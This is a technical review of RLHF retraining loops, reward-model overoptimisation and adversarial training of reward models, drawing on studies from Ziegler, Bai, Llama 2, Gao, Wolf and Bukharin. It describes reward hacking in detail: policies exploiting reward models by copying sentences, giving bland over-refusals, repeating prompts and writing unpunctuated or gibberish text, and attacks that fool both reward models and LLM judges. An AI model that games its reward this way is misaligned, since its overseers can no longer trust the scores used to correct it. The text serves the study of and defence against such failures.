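*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to text. The policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and annotators chose the best of four outputs. In the online version, annotators kept labelling outputs from the current policy while it trained. The system fitted the reward model before policy training began and refitted it 19 times, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. In the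 offline version, all the labels were for outputs of the original language model.

| Task | Labels in each version | Comparisons won by the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarise Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarise news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Retraining made no difference to style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need so little data that labels from the original model are enough. On summaries the online policy won clearly, and the offline policy for Reddit posts often got facts wrong. (The paper's introduction puts the Reddit figure at 71%, without explaining the difference.)

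The comparison is fair in design because the label counts are equal, but each result may depend heavily on chance differences between training runs. The online Reddit policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the one with 30,000. Doubling the data should not make a policy worse, so a difference of ten points or more can probably arise by chance. Human labels were too expensive for many repeat runs. The two summary results agree in direction, so a real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

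The online policies also learned a shortcut that 19 rounds of refitting did not remove. They mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Annotators preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases. They also preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. But they had wanted a different kind of summary, and annotators kept favouring the copied ones in each new batch of labels.

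Ziegler and colleagues partly blame the loop for their failure to notice. Labels went into training soon after they arrived, so by the time a check identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. A bug in any one of the connected processes also broke the whole run. They recommended working in batches instead: collecting labels, fitting the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then collecting labels on the new policy's outputs. The large chat projects that followed worked this way.

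### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a loop, run at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. On the helpfulness task, they picked the better response. On a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one.

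The case for retraining began with calibration, which is whether people prefer one response to another as often as the reward model predicts. If a response scores two points above another, people should prefer it 88% of the time. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated on ordinary pairs. But when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

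Bai and colleagues give three reasons for the fall in accuracy. Good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. New comparisons directly fix only the shortage of data. A reward model that predicts a near tie should be right only slightly more than half the time, so the similar scores are not an error. Stronger evidence of miscalibration came when crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy at different stages of training. The policies improved, but not by the amounts that the scores predicted. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to the change in the policy's responses.

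They also compared two reward models fitted to separate halves of the data, at seven sizes from 13 million parameters up, and the results pointed to the same weakness. Larger reward models stayed reliable for longer during training, while policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the largest one. The KL penalty did little to constrain the policies. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty rarely reached 0.1 points.

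Bai and colleagues concluded that the reward model lacked data on high-scoring responses, and that the policy was the best tool for producing such responses. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They deployed several snapshots at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied. The loop yielded 22,000 new comparisons, all about helpfulness.

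Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to those trained on the earlier, static data. That comparison does not show that retraining caused the improvement, because the newer policies also had about 20% more comparisons, better training settings and a reward model that could process twice as much text. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with two policies trained under identical settings. One used a reward model fitted to 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original model. The other used a reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of three sources: the original model, the weekly policies, and an intermediate system that sampled several responses, usually 16, and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

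This rules out the amount of data and the training settings as explanations. It leaves some others:

- A third of the mixture came from the intermediate system, which needed a reward model but no retraining loop. A comparison between that system's data and the weekly data would have separated the two.
- Each policy trained partly on the prompts from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed too.
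- The group of crowdworkers changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think that its quality probably improved, and mention this as a complication in judging the online data.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that comparisons of better responses make a better reward model than the same number of comparisons of early responses, but weaker evidence for the weekly loop in particular. It also measures how much people liked the policies, which can rise even if the gap between score and quality does not narrow.

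The final reward model ordered 74% of held-out pairs correctly when the responses came from the original model, 70% when they came from the intermediate system and 67% when they came from the weekly policies. It was least accurate on the weekly policies' responses, the newest of the three, even though it had been trained on others from the same policies. Some of this decline is expected because good responses are harder to rank against each other. All three figures are for the final model, so they don't measure how much retraining raised its accuracy.

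The weekly data did not address the project's most obvious exploit. Earlier in the project, many policies had answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Crowdworkers on the harmfulness task had always picked the worse response, so the data contained little information about how to answer a difficult request well. A bland refusal scored about as well as any response could. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the range. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also proposed collecting comparisons in which people choose the best response to a harmful request, but left that for later.

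New comparisons also could not correct errors in the crowdworkers' own judgement. Bai and colleagues did not expect the crowdworkers to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. If a reward model learns from these judgements to give invented links high scores, it will keep doing so even after repeated retraining with the same annotators.

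### Five versions of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its openly released chat models, describes weekly labelling on a larger scale, with 1.4 million comparisons where Anthropic had 162,000. Meta produced five successive versions of the policy. Before each new round, it collected comparisons of responses from the latest version because, according to earlier work cited in the report, a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on responses unlike those it was trained on. Meta also kept older public preference data in the training mixture, partly hoping to prevent reward hacking.

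The policies improved over the five versions, but these results don't isolate the effect of retraining. Later versions had more comparisons and more prompts, and reward-model accuracy was still rising with the amount of data. The training method also changed. Through the fourth version, Meta sampled many responses per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. After that, it added a stage of reinforcement learning. A run with the newest policy and an old reward model, or with the same number of comparisons all taken from the first version, would have helped separate these causes.

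Meta checked for overoptimisation by scoring the policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. It found no divergence from the main reward models' scores and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. But the main reward models had also trained on public data, so they could share errors with the second one. When GPT-4 compared the responses with ChatGPT's, the latest version still won more than 60% of the time, but its lead was smaller than under Meta's own reward models.

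Meta also found that the third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. From then on, Meta included the best samples from all earlier versions. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures. The decline came from how Meta selected the policy's training data, so a more accurate reward model alone might not have prevented it.

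### After Llama 2

Cost has been the main obstacle to wider use of these loops. The 2024 survey *RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated rounds of human labelling effective but expensive and slow. According to Lambert, the two main challenges in the area are still the cost of collecting preference data and the need to collect it on the current policy's responses.

One response has been to keep collecting fresh outputs but to label them with a model instead of human raters. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe for developers who cannot afford continuing human feedback. They trained a preference model on a range of public datasets and used it to judge the policy's new responses in each round. This makes each round cheap, but any error in the preference model passes into the new labels.

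Other researchers have since updated the reward model during a single training run, or used a gold reward model as the annotator. With a gold reward model, they can measure how much error remains after each round, which none of the chat projects could do with human labels.

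## Four rounds of retraining measured against a known reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a formula to the rise and fall of the gold reward in simulations where a large gold model replaces human judges. The formula describes a single training run, but it also predicts the gain from retraining.

### The curve for a single round

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. If the starting model's average gold reward counts as zero, the gold reward during reinforcement learning follows

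R(d) = d (α − γ log d)

where α and γ are constants fitted to each reward model. Quality rises at first because the α term dominates, then falls as log d grows. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/γ − 1), where the gold reward is γd. With illustrative values of 0.6 for α and 0.2 for γ, the gold reward peaks at 1.5 when the divergence is about 55, and it is back at zero when the divergence is about 400.

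The peak comes later with larger reward models because their γ is smaller. Their α is almost the same, so the early gains are no faster. More comparisons also helped, but only past about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

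The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The gold reward at a given divergence did not depend on the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward.

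### What repeated rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues ran no retraining rounds, but they worked out what their formula implies for them. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and every round follows the same curve from its own starting point. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − γ log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

R(d) = d (α − γ log d + γ log k)

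The gain over a single round of the same total length is γd log k. Two rounds gain 0.69γd, a third adds 0.41γd and a fourth 0.29γd, so returns diminish even if every retraining works equally well. The peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the distance. With the illustrative values above, four rounds would reach a gold reward of 5.9, compared with 1.5 for one round. On these assumptions, a fixed number of retraining rounds postpones overoptimisation, but quality would still peak and decline if the last round ran too long.

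The derivation assumes that α and γ are the same in every round and that distances add up from one round to the next. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail for very short rounds and called for experiments with several rounds to check the assumptions.

### How Wolf and colleagues ran the loop

Wolf and colleagues ran such experiments in 2025. They adapted the set-up of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which had repeated the gold-model method for single rounds. The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, already fine-tuned on example answers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. Each round had four steps:

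1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model marked the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model, starting from the same base model every time, made five passes over the comparisons.
4. A policy trained on the reward model for 6,000 steps, with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001. Every 300 steps, the researchers scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model.

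Wolf and colleagues varied which comparisons the reward model learned from, how they combined the reward models from different rounds, and where the policy restarted. They repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds. One sequence of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single processor, plus 18 hours of gold-model scoring.

### Which comparisons to keep

In the first round, the gold reward rose, then fell, dropping below zero once the divergence passed about 200. This is well above the divergence in Bai and colleagues' chat project, which was typically below 100. To compare ways of handling the data, Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from the supervised model each round and used only the newest reward model. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons they had kept.

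Pooling every comparison collected so far worked best, most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round. With pooled data, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round. For most versions the improvement slowed after three rounds, and all of them still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after four.

Pooling helps partly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 training comparisons, while the alternatives still had 1,000. Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 lies between the two, although it may not apply to different models. Wolf and colleagues also connect the result to the known benefit of more data.

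The versions with a constant amount of data are a better test of retraining itself. In one, the reward model learned only from the newest comparisons. The first and fourth reward models were each trained on 1,000 pairs from the same faultless labeller, and in the published algorithm the instructions are the same every round. The main difference was which policy had written the answers. Policies trained against the first reward model collapsed at high divergence, but those trained against the fourth did not. Bai and colleagues could not isolate this effect because their prompts and annotators changed along with the policy. This version had only four seeds, but another version, which drew equally on all rounds and used the same total amount of data, gave similar results with eight.

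Discarding old comparisons saves little, because every version needs 4,000 human labels. Making one training pass in each of the four rounds covers 10,000 pairs in total with pooling, instead of 4,000, but training a small reward model costs little compared with human labelling. Christiano and colleagues had a reason to drop old labels in their Atari runs, where the early clips came from a policy that had learned nothing. In these experiments, the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, so the oldest pairs still represented the answers every run began with.

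### Combining reward models from different rounds

Wolf and colleagues also tried to preserve information from earlier rounds with less computation by combining the reward models instead of the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or parameters did little better than using the newest model alone.

An example suggests why. Suppose the first three reward models each overrate an exploit by three points and the fourth, which was trained on the exploit, scores it correctly. The average still overrates it by 2.25 points. Taking the lowest score removes the error if the models' scores are on a common scale. But it also keeps any one model's unfairly low score, and models trained on different rounds will give many such scores to answers unlike their own training data.

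More accurate ensemble members helped, as expected. With 160-million-parameter reward models, score averaging and the lowest-score rule improved more than any other method, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as pooling the data. Both methods reduce reward-model training but slow policy training.

### Where to restart the policy

To isolate the effect of the policy's starting point, Wolf and colleagues compared versions that all sampled data equally from every round. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every round. Those that continued from the last checkpoint overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though they had a new reward model each time.

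Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. Long training concentrates a policy's probability on a few kinds of answer, so the policy rarely samples anything better for the new reward model to reinforce. When every answer shares an exploit, the labeller can't mark one answer down for it, so the comparisons don't show that the exploit is bad. Even a correct penalty for the exploit cancels out when the advantages are computed.

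Gao and colleagues' formula, by contrast, describes a policy that continues from round to round, and it predicts large gains only if each round stops before its peak. In the earlier example, a round that stops at a divergence of 55 adds 1.5 points, while one that runs past 400 leaves the policy worse than when the round began. A developer who wants to continue from the latest policy therefore has to notice overoptimisation early, without a gold reward. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for any method that doesn't restart.

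The compromise, which starts each round from parameters between the previous round's first and last ones, improved steadily on average but could not recover the most badly overoptimised runs. It did much better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that with more rounds it might match restarting.

Restarting discards progress and is also a harder test of the reward model, since a new policy may find loopholes that earlier ones missed. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen Atari reward models failed that test in three games. The pooled reward models held up better, perhaps because every policy in the loop started from the same supervised model, so the comparisons covered much of what the next policy would produce.

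### Errors that average scores hide

Two reward models can give the same average score and still disagree badly about a small share of answers. If those answers get the highest scores, training will reinforce them. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores. They first rescaled each set to have mean zero and variance one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

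MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(g, g′)] − 2 E[k(p, g)]

Here p and p′ are two randomly chosen proxy scores, g and g′ are two randomly chosen gold scores, and k measures the similarity of two scores, equalling one when they are identical and falling towards zero as they move apart. The result is zero if the proxy and gold scores have the same distribution.

For example, let half of the gold scores be −1 and half +1. Let 90% of the proxy scores be −1/3 and 10% be +3. Both sets have mean zero and variance one, but the proxy puts a tenth of the answers far above the rest. With k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the squared discrepancy is 0.28.

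In the runs with pooled data, the discrepancy fell at first, as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the latest comparisons, then rose again at high divergence. This happened in all four rounds, most sharply in the first. Even the fourth reward model became less reliable as its policy moved beyond the data, so retraining seems to have postponed the problem rather than fully solved it.

The discrepancy compares two collections of scores without checking which answer received which score, so a proxy that ranked every answer in reverse order could have a discrepancy of zero if the scores were symmetrically distributed. Rescaling also hides any inflation that affects all answers equally. Keeping only the newest comparisons produced a consistently low discrepancy in the fourth round, yet pooling led to better policies. Neither the discrepancy nor the average gap reveals which exploits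 caused it, so the experiments cannot show whether the remaining errors were old or new.

### Whether more rounds would finish the job

A retraining loop has settled when training a policy on the reward model and then refitting the reward model to that policy's answers gives back the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues draw on a theorem about predictions that change the data they are later tested on. The theorem guarantees steady convergence to a settled state under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers.

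Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because with a weak KL penalty a tiny change in scores can shift the policy a long way. The loop is therefore not guaranteed to settle. Even if it did, the reward model could still contain errors, because it would only be the best fit its size allows.

Gauthier and colleagues simulated a retraining loop in which the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward had a single peak. The reward model was a small network retrained on a memory of only 50 samples. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. A larger reward model helped, as it did in Wolf and colleagues' runs.

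They also tested a correction that lowers the score of answers whose reward the next refit is likely to reduce, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. With access to the true preferences, the correction produced a policy that won 63% of the decided comparisons against the standard loop. A practical version without that access won 55%, and 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties. All versions retrained the reward model, so these results do not show that the standard loop was worse than not retraining at all.

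### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether reweighting the old comparisons can replace new labels. Their method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, refits the reward model to the reweighted comparisons, and continues training from the same policy. The KL penalty then measures divergence from that policy instead of the original one. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. The table shows the share of answers it preferred to a reference answer, with standard reinforcement learning and with three stages of the new method.

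| Policy and task | Standard | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row is an average over several seeds. The method also raised the win rate from 57% to 70% when GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial language model, replaced the gold model as labeller and judge.

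The reweighting probably did not produce most of this. In a separate test on one small policy, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the full method's gain.

The weights used in the fit were almost equal, because exact weights vary too much to be usable. If a policy has become 1.2 times as likely to produce each token of a 50-token answer, the whole answer is about 9,100 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of 83 million. A few pairs like that would determine the entire fit. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 83 million into 1.018. Larger powers, up to 0.03, did not consistently help or hurt.

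The refitted reward model may have helped simply because a second model fitted to nearly the same data will have somewhat different chance errors, so exploits of the first model may no longer earn high reward. Refitting with exactly equal weights would test this.

Collecting new answers without reliable labels did not work either. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that samples answers from the current policy and labels them automatically. With the smallest policy, the method won 57% of summary comparisons, compared with 63% for standard training, though its results varied widely between seeds. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports better results, including faster gains in true reward, from adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers in a different way.

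### Larger models and less convenient errors

A 410-million-parameter policy is much smaller than deployed models. Wolf and colleagues justify its size by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size barely changes the curve, but that finding comes from only two policies, both larger than this one. Wang and colleagues' survey describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across model sizes and training methods. This supports the general pattern but does not show how many rounds a large model would need or how much error would remain.

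The loop also makes retraining look more effective because it starts with a reward model trained on only 1,000 comparisons, which has much room to improve. Meta had 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. A developer with a good first reward model should expect smaller gains from the next few thousand labels.

The gold model's judgements are consistent and, by definition, correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their own simulations, because it leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. That difference kept Ziegler and colleagues' policies copying sentences through 19 rounds of refitting.

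A reward model can learn the wrong preference even from correct labels. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) came closest to repeating the experiment at a larger scale, pooling all comparisons and restarting a 7-billion-parameter policy from the initial model each round. They had deliberately given this policy an unwanted habit that appeared mostly in its better answers. The labeller, GPT-4.1, did not favour the habit itself, but the reward model learned to favour it.

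The habit spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, and retraining did not largely suppress it until the fifth. By then, most of the new pairs showed the habit in both answers, so a smaller share of the pool rewarded it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in that round. The set-up is artificial, but it shows that four rounds can be too few to suppress a habit, even with pooled data and a fresh start.

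Ordinary sampling worked well for Wolf and colleagues partly because they let each policy overoptimise. After 6,000 steps, a policy's exploits were presumably common enough to appear in many of the next 1,000 pairs. Developers usually try to stop earlier, when exploits are rare. If one answer in 1,000 shows an exploit, a round of 1,000 pairs (2,000 answers) will contain about two examples and has a 14% chance of containing none. Finding more would require far more labels or a deliberate search for answers that the reward model scores too highly.

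## Searching for reward-model errors with an adversarial policy

Finding an exploit that appears in one answer in 1,000 takes many samples if the developer samples answers in the ordinary way. A developer can instead train a separate policy to produce such answers and add them to the reward model's data before the main training run. Amodei and colleagues proposed this kind of search in 2016, to find cases where the reward and a person's judgement disagree. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, built a version called Adv-RM, which needs no new human labels because it uses a second reward model in place of the person's judgement.

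### How Adv-RM works

Adv-RM attacks one reward model, the target, and uses the second as a check on it. Both give scores on a common scale, with mean zero and standard deviation one. The adversarial policy starts as an ordinary chat model and learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target scores highly and the second model scores poorly. For a response y to a prompt x, its reward is

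R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)  if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C  otherwise

Here R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's score. The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the ordinary chat model's responses to the same prompt. The constant C is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight λ. Suppose response A scores 4 with the target and 2 with the second model, while response B scores 1 and −1. The gap is two points for each response, but both models rate A as good, so B is more likely to be a bad response that the target overrates. With λ at 10, A earns 4 − 20 = −16 and B earns 1 + 10 = 11.

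The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the responses that the adversarial policy writes during its training. Keep those that pass the threshold and have a value of R₁ − λR₂ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
2. Pair each attack with an ordinary response to the same prompt, chosen from those that the target scores above average. Mark the ordinary response as preferred.
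3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
4. Attack the new reward model, add the new pairs to the enlarged data and train from scratch again.

After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded, and Bukharin and colleagues stopped there.

The target ranks all of these pairs incorrectly, so they have a large effect on training. The labels require no human annotation, but they depend on the assumption that a response with such an unusual disagreement is bad.

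### Disagreement as a sign of a bad response

Bukharin and colleagues tested that assumption using a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true, or gold, reward. They trained two 8-billion-parameter proxies on the same pairs in different orders. The correlation between the disagreement measure and the gold reward was −0.05 on the ordinary chat model's responses and −0.70 on the adversarial policy's. The target's scores were similar in both sets, so they do not explain the difference.

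An ensemble's disagreement is therefore good evidence of a bad response when it is extreme, but hardly any evidence when it is mild. Developers who subtract disagreement from the reward throughout training are thus mostly adding noise while the policy still writes ordinary responses.

Removing parts of the method made attacks succeed less often. An attack counted as a success only if the target scored the response above average and the response's gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts, compared with 73% without the filter and 16% with equal weights for the two reward models. Without the threshold it never succeeded. The policy could then collect reward for text that both models score low. With λ at 10, for example, a response that both score at −3 would earn 27 points.

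An ordinary policy, trained on the target for three times the best number of steps, met the same standard on less than 3% of prompts. Most of its responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The adversarial policy found errors that ordinary training had barely reached. But unlike exploits from an ordinary training run, its attacks may be ones that the real policy would never learn.

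### Attacks on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the adversarial response to an ordinary one and the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
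| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each pair, judged about 50 pairs per method, so the two lower human figures are uncertain by five or six points either way. By the same human judgement, responses from an overoptimised ordinary policy succeeded 18% to 24% of the time.

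The human judges and Llama 405B disagree sharply about the middle row. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial text can fool a language-model judge too. This judge and this reward model both come from the Llama family, so they may make some of the same errors. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because it counted an attack as failed if a model judge's preference changed when the two responses were shown in the opposite order. A developer with only the Llama judge would have concluded that this reward model was fairly robust.

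The attacks rarely worked on a different reward model. Transfer involving the Skywork model was weak, and the attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. These weaknesses seem specific to each trained network, so a reward model retrained from scratch could lose the old ones and acquire others, and each new version needs its own search.

### Longer training, slightly better policies

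To test whether the added pairs help a policy, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on public human preference data, with and without them, and used the reward models to train policies. With Adv-RM, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps, according to judge models. In the gold-reward experiments, the gold reward fell much less toward the end of training than with a conventional reward model, but its peak was only slightly higher.

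Adv-RM therefore mostly postpones the decline. A developer who could tell exactly when to stop training would get nearly as good a policy from the conventional reward model. Few can, so a wider range of safe stopping points is still useful.

Some of that margin may not depend on adversarial search, since simply adding obviously bad text to the training data seems to help. An earlier method called RRM adds pairs in which the rejected response is a random response to a different prompt. It performed well in the same tests, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM.

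The average RewardBench score rose only from 83.29 to 83.99. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat pairs and fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on easy ones. Bukharin and colleagues had also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so the 0.7-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. A developer comparing the two models on RewardBench would have had no reason to expect their training runs to differ so much.

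Conventional training took 224 hours of computing on A100 processors, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round adds another 224 hours, 192 for the adversarial policy and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. Bukharin and colleagues did not compare this with a loop like Wolf and colleagues', which would spend the extra resources on labelling the latest policy's answers.

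### Why too many adversarial pairs did harm

In the gold-reward setting, Bukharin and colleagues varied how many of Adv-RM's adversarial pairs they used to train the reward model, then measured the final performance of a policy trained on each version. About 1,000 pairs gave the best policy, and larger numbers made it worse. They suggest that the attacks are not very diverse, so the reward model overfits when too many are added.

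The adversarial examples probably lack diversity, because if dropping the punctuation works, the policy gains little by trying anything else. But low diversity explains more easily why extra pairs stop helping than why they hurt. Once the reward model ranks unpunctuated text correctly by a wide margin, another thousand examples should barely change it.

The policy can get worse only if the reward model learns something wrong from the extra pairs. Mistaken labels are an unlikely cause here, because in the gold-reward setting the gold model rated the attack as the worse response in 99% of cases on training prompts.

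The way Adv-RM builds its pairs may be a better explanation. Every preferred response comes from the ordinary chat model, and every rejected one comes from a policy that has moved away from it. A reward model can therefore fit all the pairs by favouring responses that resemble the chat model's. This would act like a stronger KL penalty, preventing some exploits but also limiting real improvement, which is consistent with the small rise in peak quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested neither this explanation nor their own. Varying the number of distinct weaknesses while keeping the number of pairs fixed would test theirs, and replacing some of the preferred responses with good ones from later policies would test this one.

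In this experiment they measured how well the policies did but not the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, so the results also do not establish overfitting in the strict sense.

The limit of 1,000 pairs probably depends on how varied the attacks are and how much ordinary data is mixed with them. Baldo and colleagues added about 15 times as many pairs, but theirs covered a growing list of habits. Bukharin and colleagues also found minimal gain after the second round of attacks.

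### When the attack stops working

By the end of the second round, the adversarial policy could no longer find successful attacks. However, this was one kind of search, with one starting policy and limited training, and an attack counted as a success only if the second reward model scored it low enough. Errors may still remain that the search did not reach, or that it reached but the second model did not flag.

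In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one type of attack often gives little protection against others. They also warn that a model can look robust because the attack was too weak. Their own attacks tested 256 edited versions of a text at each step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 versions in total. They point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their reward models against standard attacks like these. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 gave gibberish higher scores than GPT-5's answers. A search limited to readable text can miss such errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test reward models trained with Adv-RM.

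Combining several types of attack partly addresses this problem. Tamber and colleagues report that a mixture of training methods protected reward models better than any single method, and that reward models trained this way reduced reward hacking. This result also makes it more plausible that low diversity explains the limit on Adv-RM's data.

A broader search would not help find an error that both reward models share. Suppose a response deserves −1 and both models give it 2. With λ at 10, the adversarial policy's reward for that response is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18. Its reward for a mediocre response that scores 0.5 with the target model and 0 with the second model is 0.5. Adversarial training therefore moves the policy away from the shared error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss such responses. The risk is greatest when the two models learn from the same comparisons.

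Sometimes the second model may be wrong instead of the target. If it gives −2 to a good response that the target correctly scores at 2, the response earns 22 and enters the new data as a rejected example. Retraining then copies the second model's error into the target. The human judgements give a rough idea of how often this might happen. About a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models were not clearly worse than the ordinary response, though some may have been ties.

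### Searching with the reward model's own scores

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid the second reward model altogether. Their method, REFORM, writes each test response one token at a time. A language model proposes its five most likely next tokens, and the target reward model scores the text so far with each one added. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, REFORM takes the proposals from a model trained on preference pairs with the labels reversed, and picks the token with the highest value of

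r(x, text so far + token) + α log π(token)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the language model's probability for the token, and α sets the weight given to fluent text. The reward model was trained on whole responses, so its scores for unfinished text are only approximate.

Unlike Adv-RM, REFORM also looks for good responses that the reward model underrates. For this search, it takes proposals from a language model trained on the correct labels and favours those the reward model scores low. Whether REFORM is looking for overrated or underrated responses, it labels each one according to which language model proposed it. It therefore cannot miss an error because two reward models share a bias, but it can still miss one because of a bias in the preference data, since the language models learned from the same data.

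Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model already ordered most confidently. They cite earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. They kept a new response only if it reversed the order of its pair, added the corrected pairs to the original data and retrained from scratch. The helpfulness and harmlessness data set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and the BeaverTails safety data set grew from 73,907 to 81,297. The version of RRM they tested used eight times the original data.

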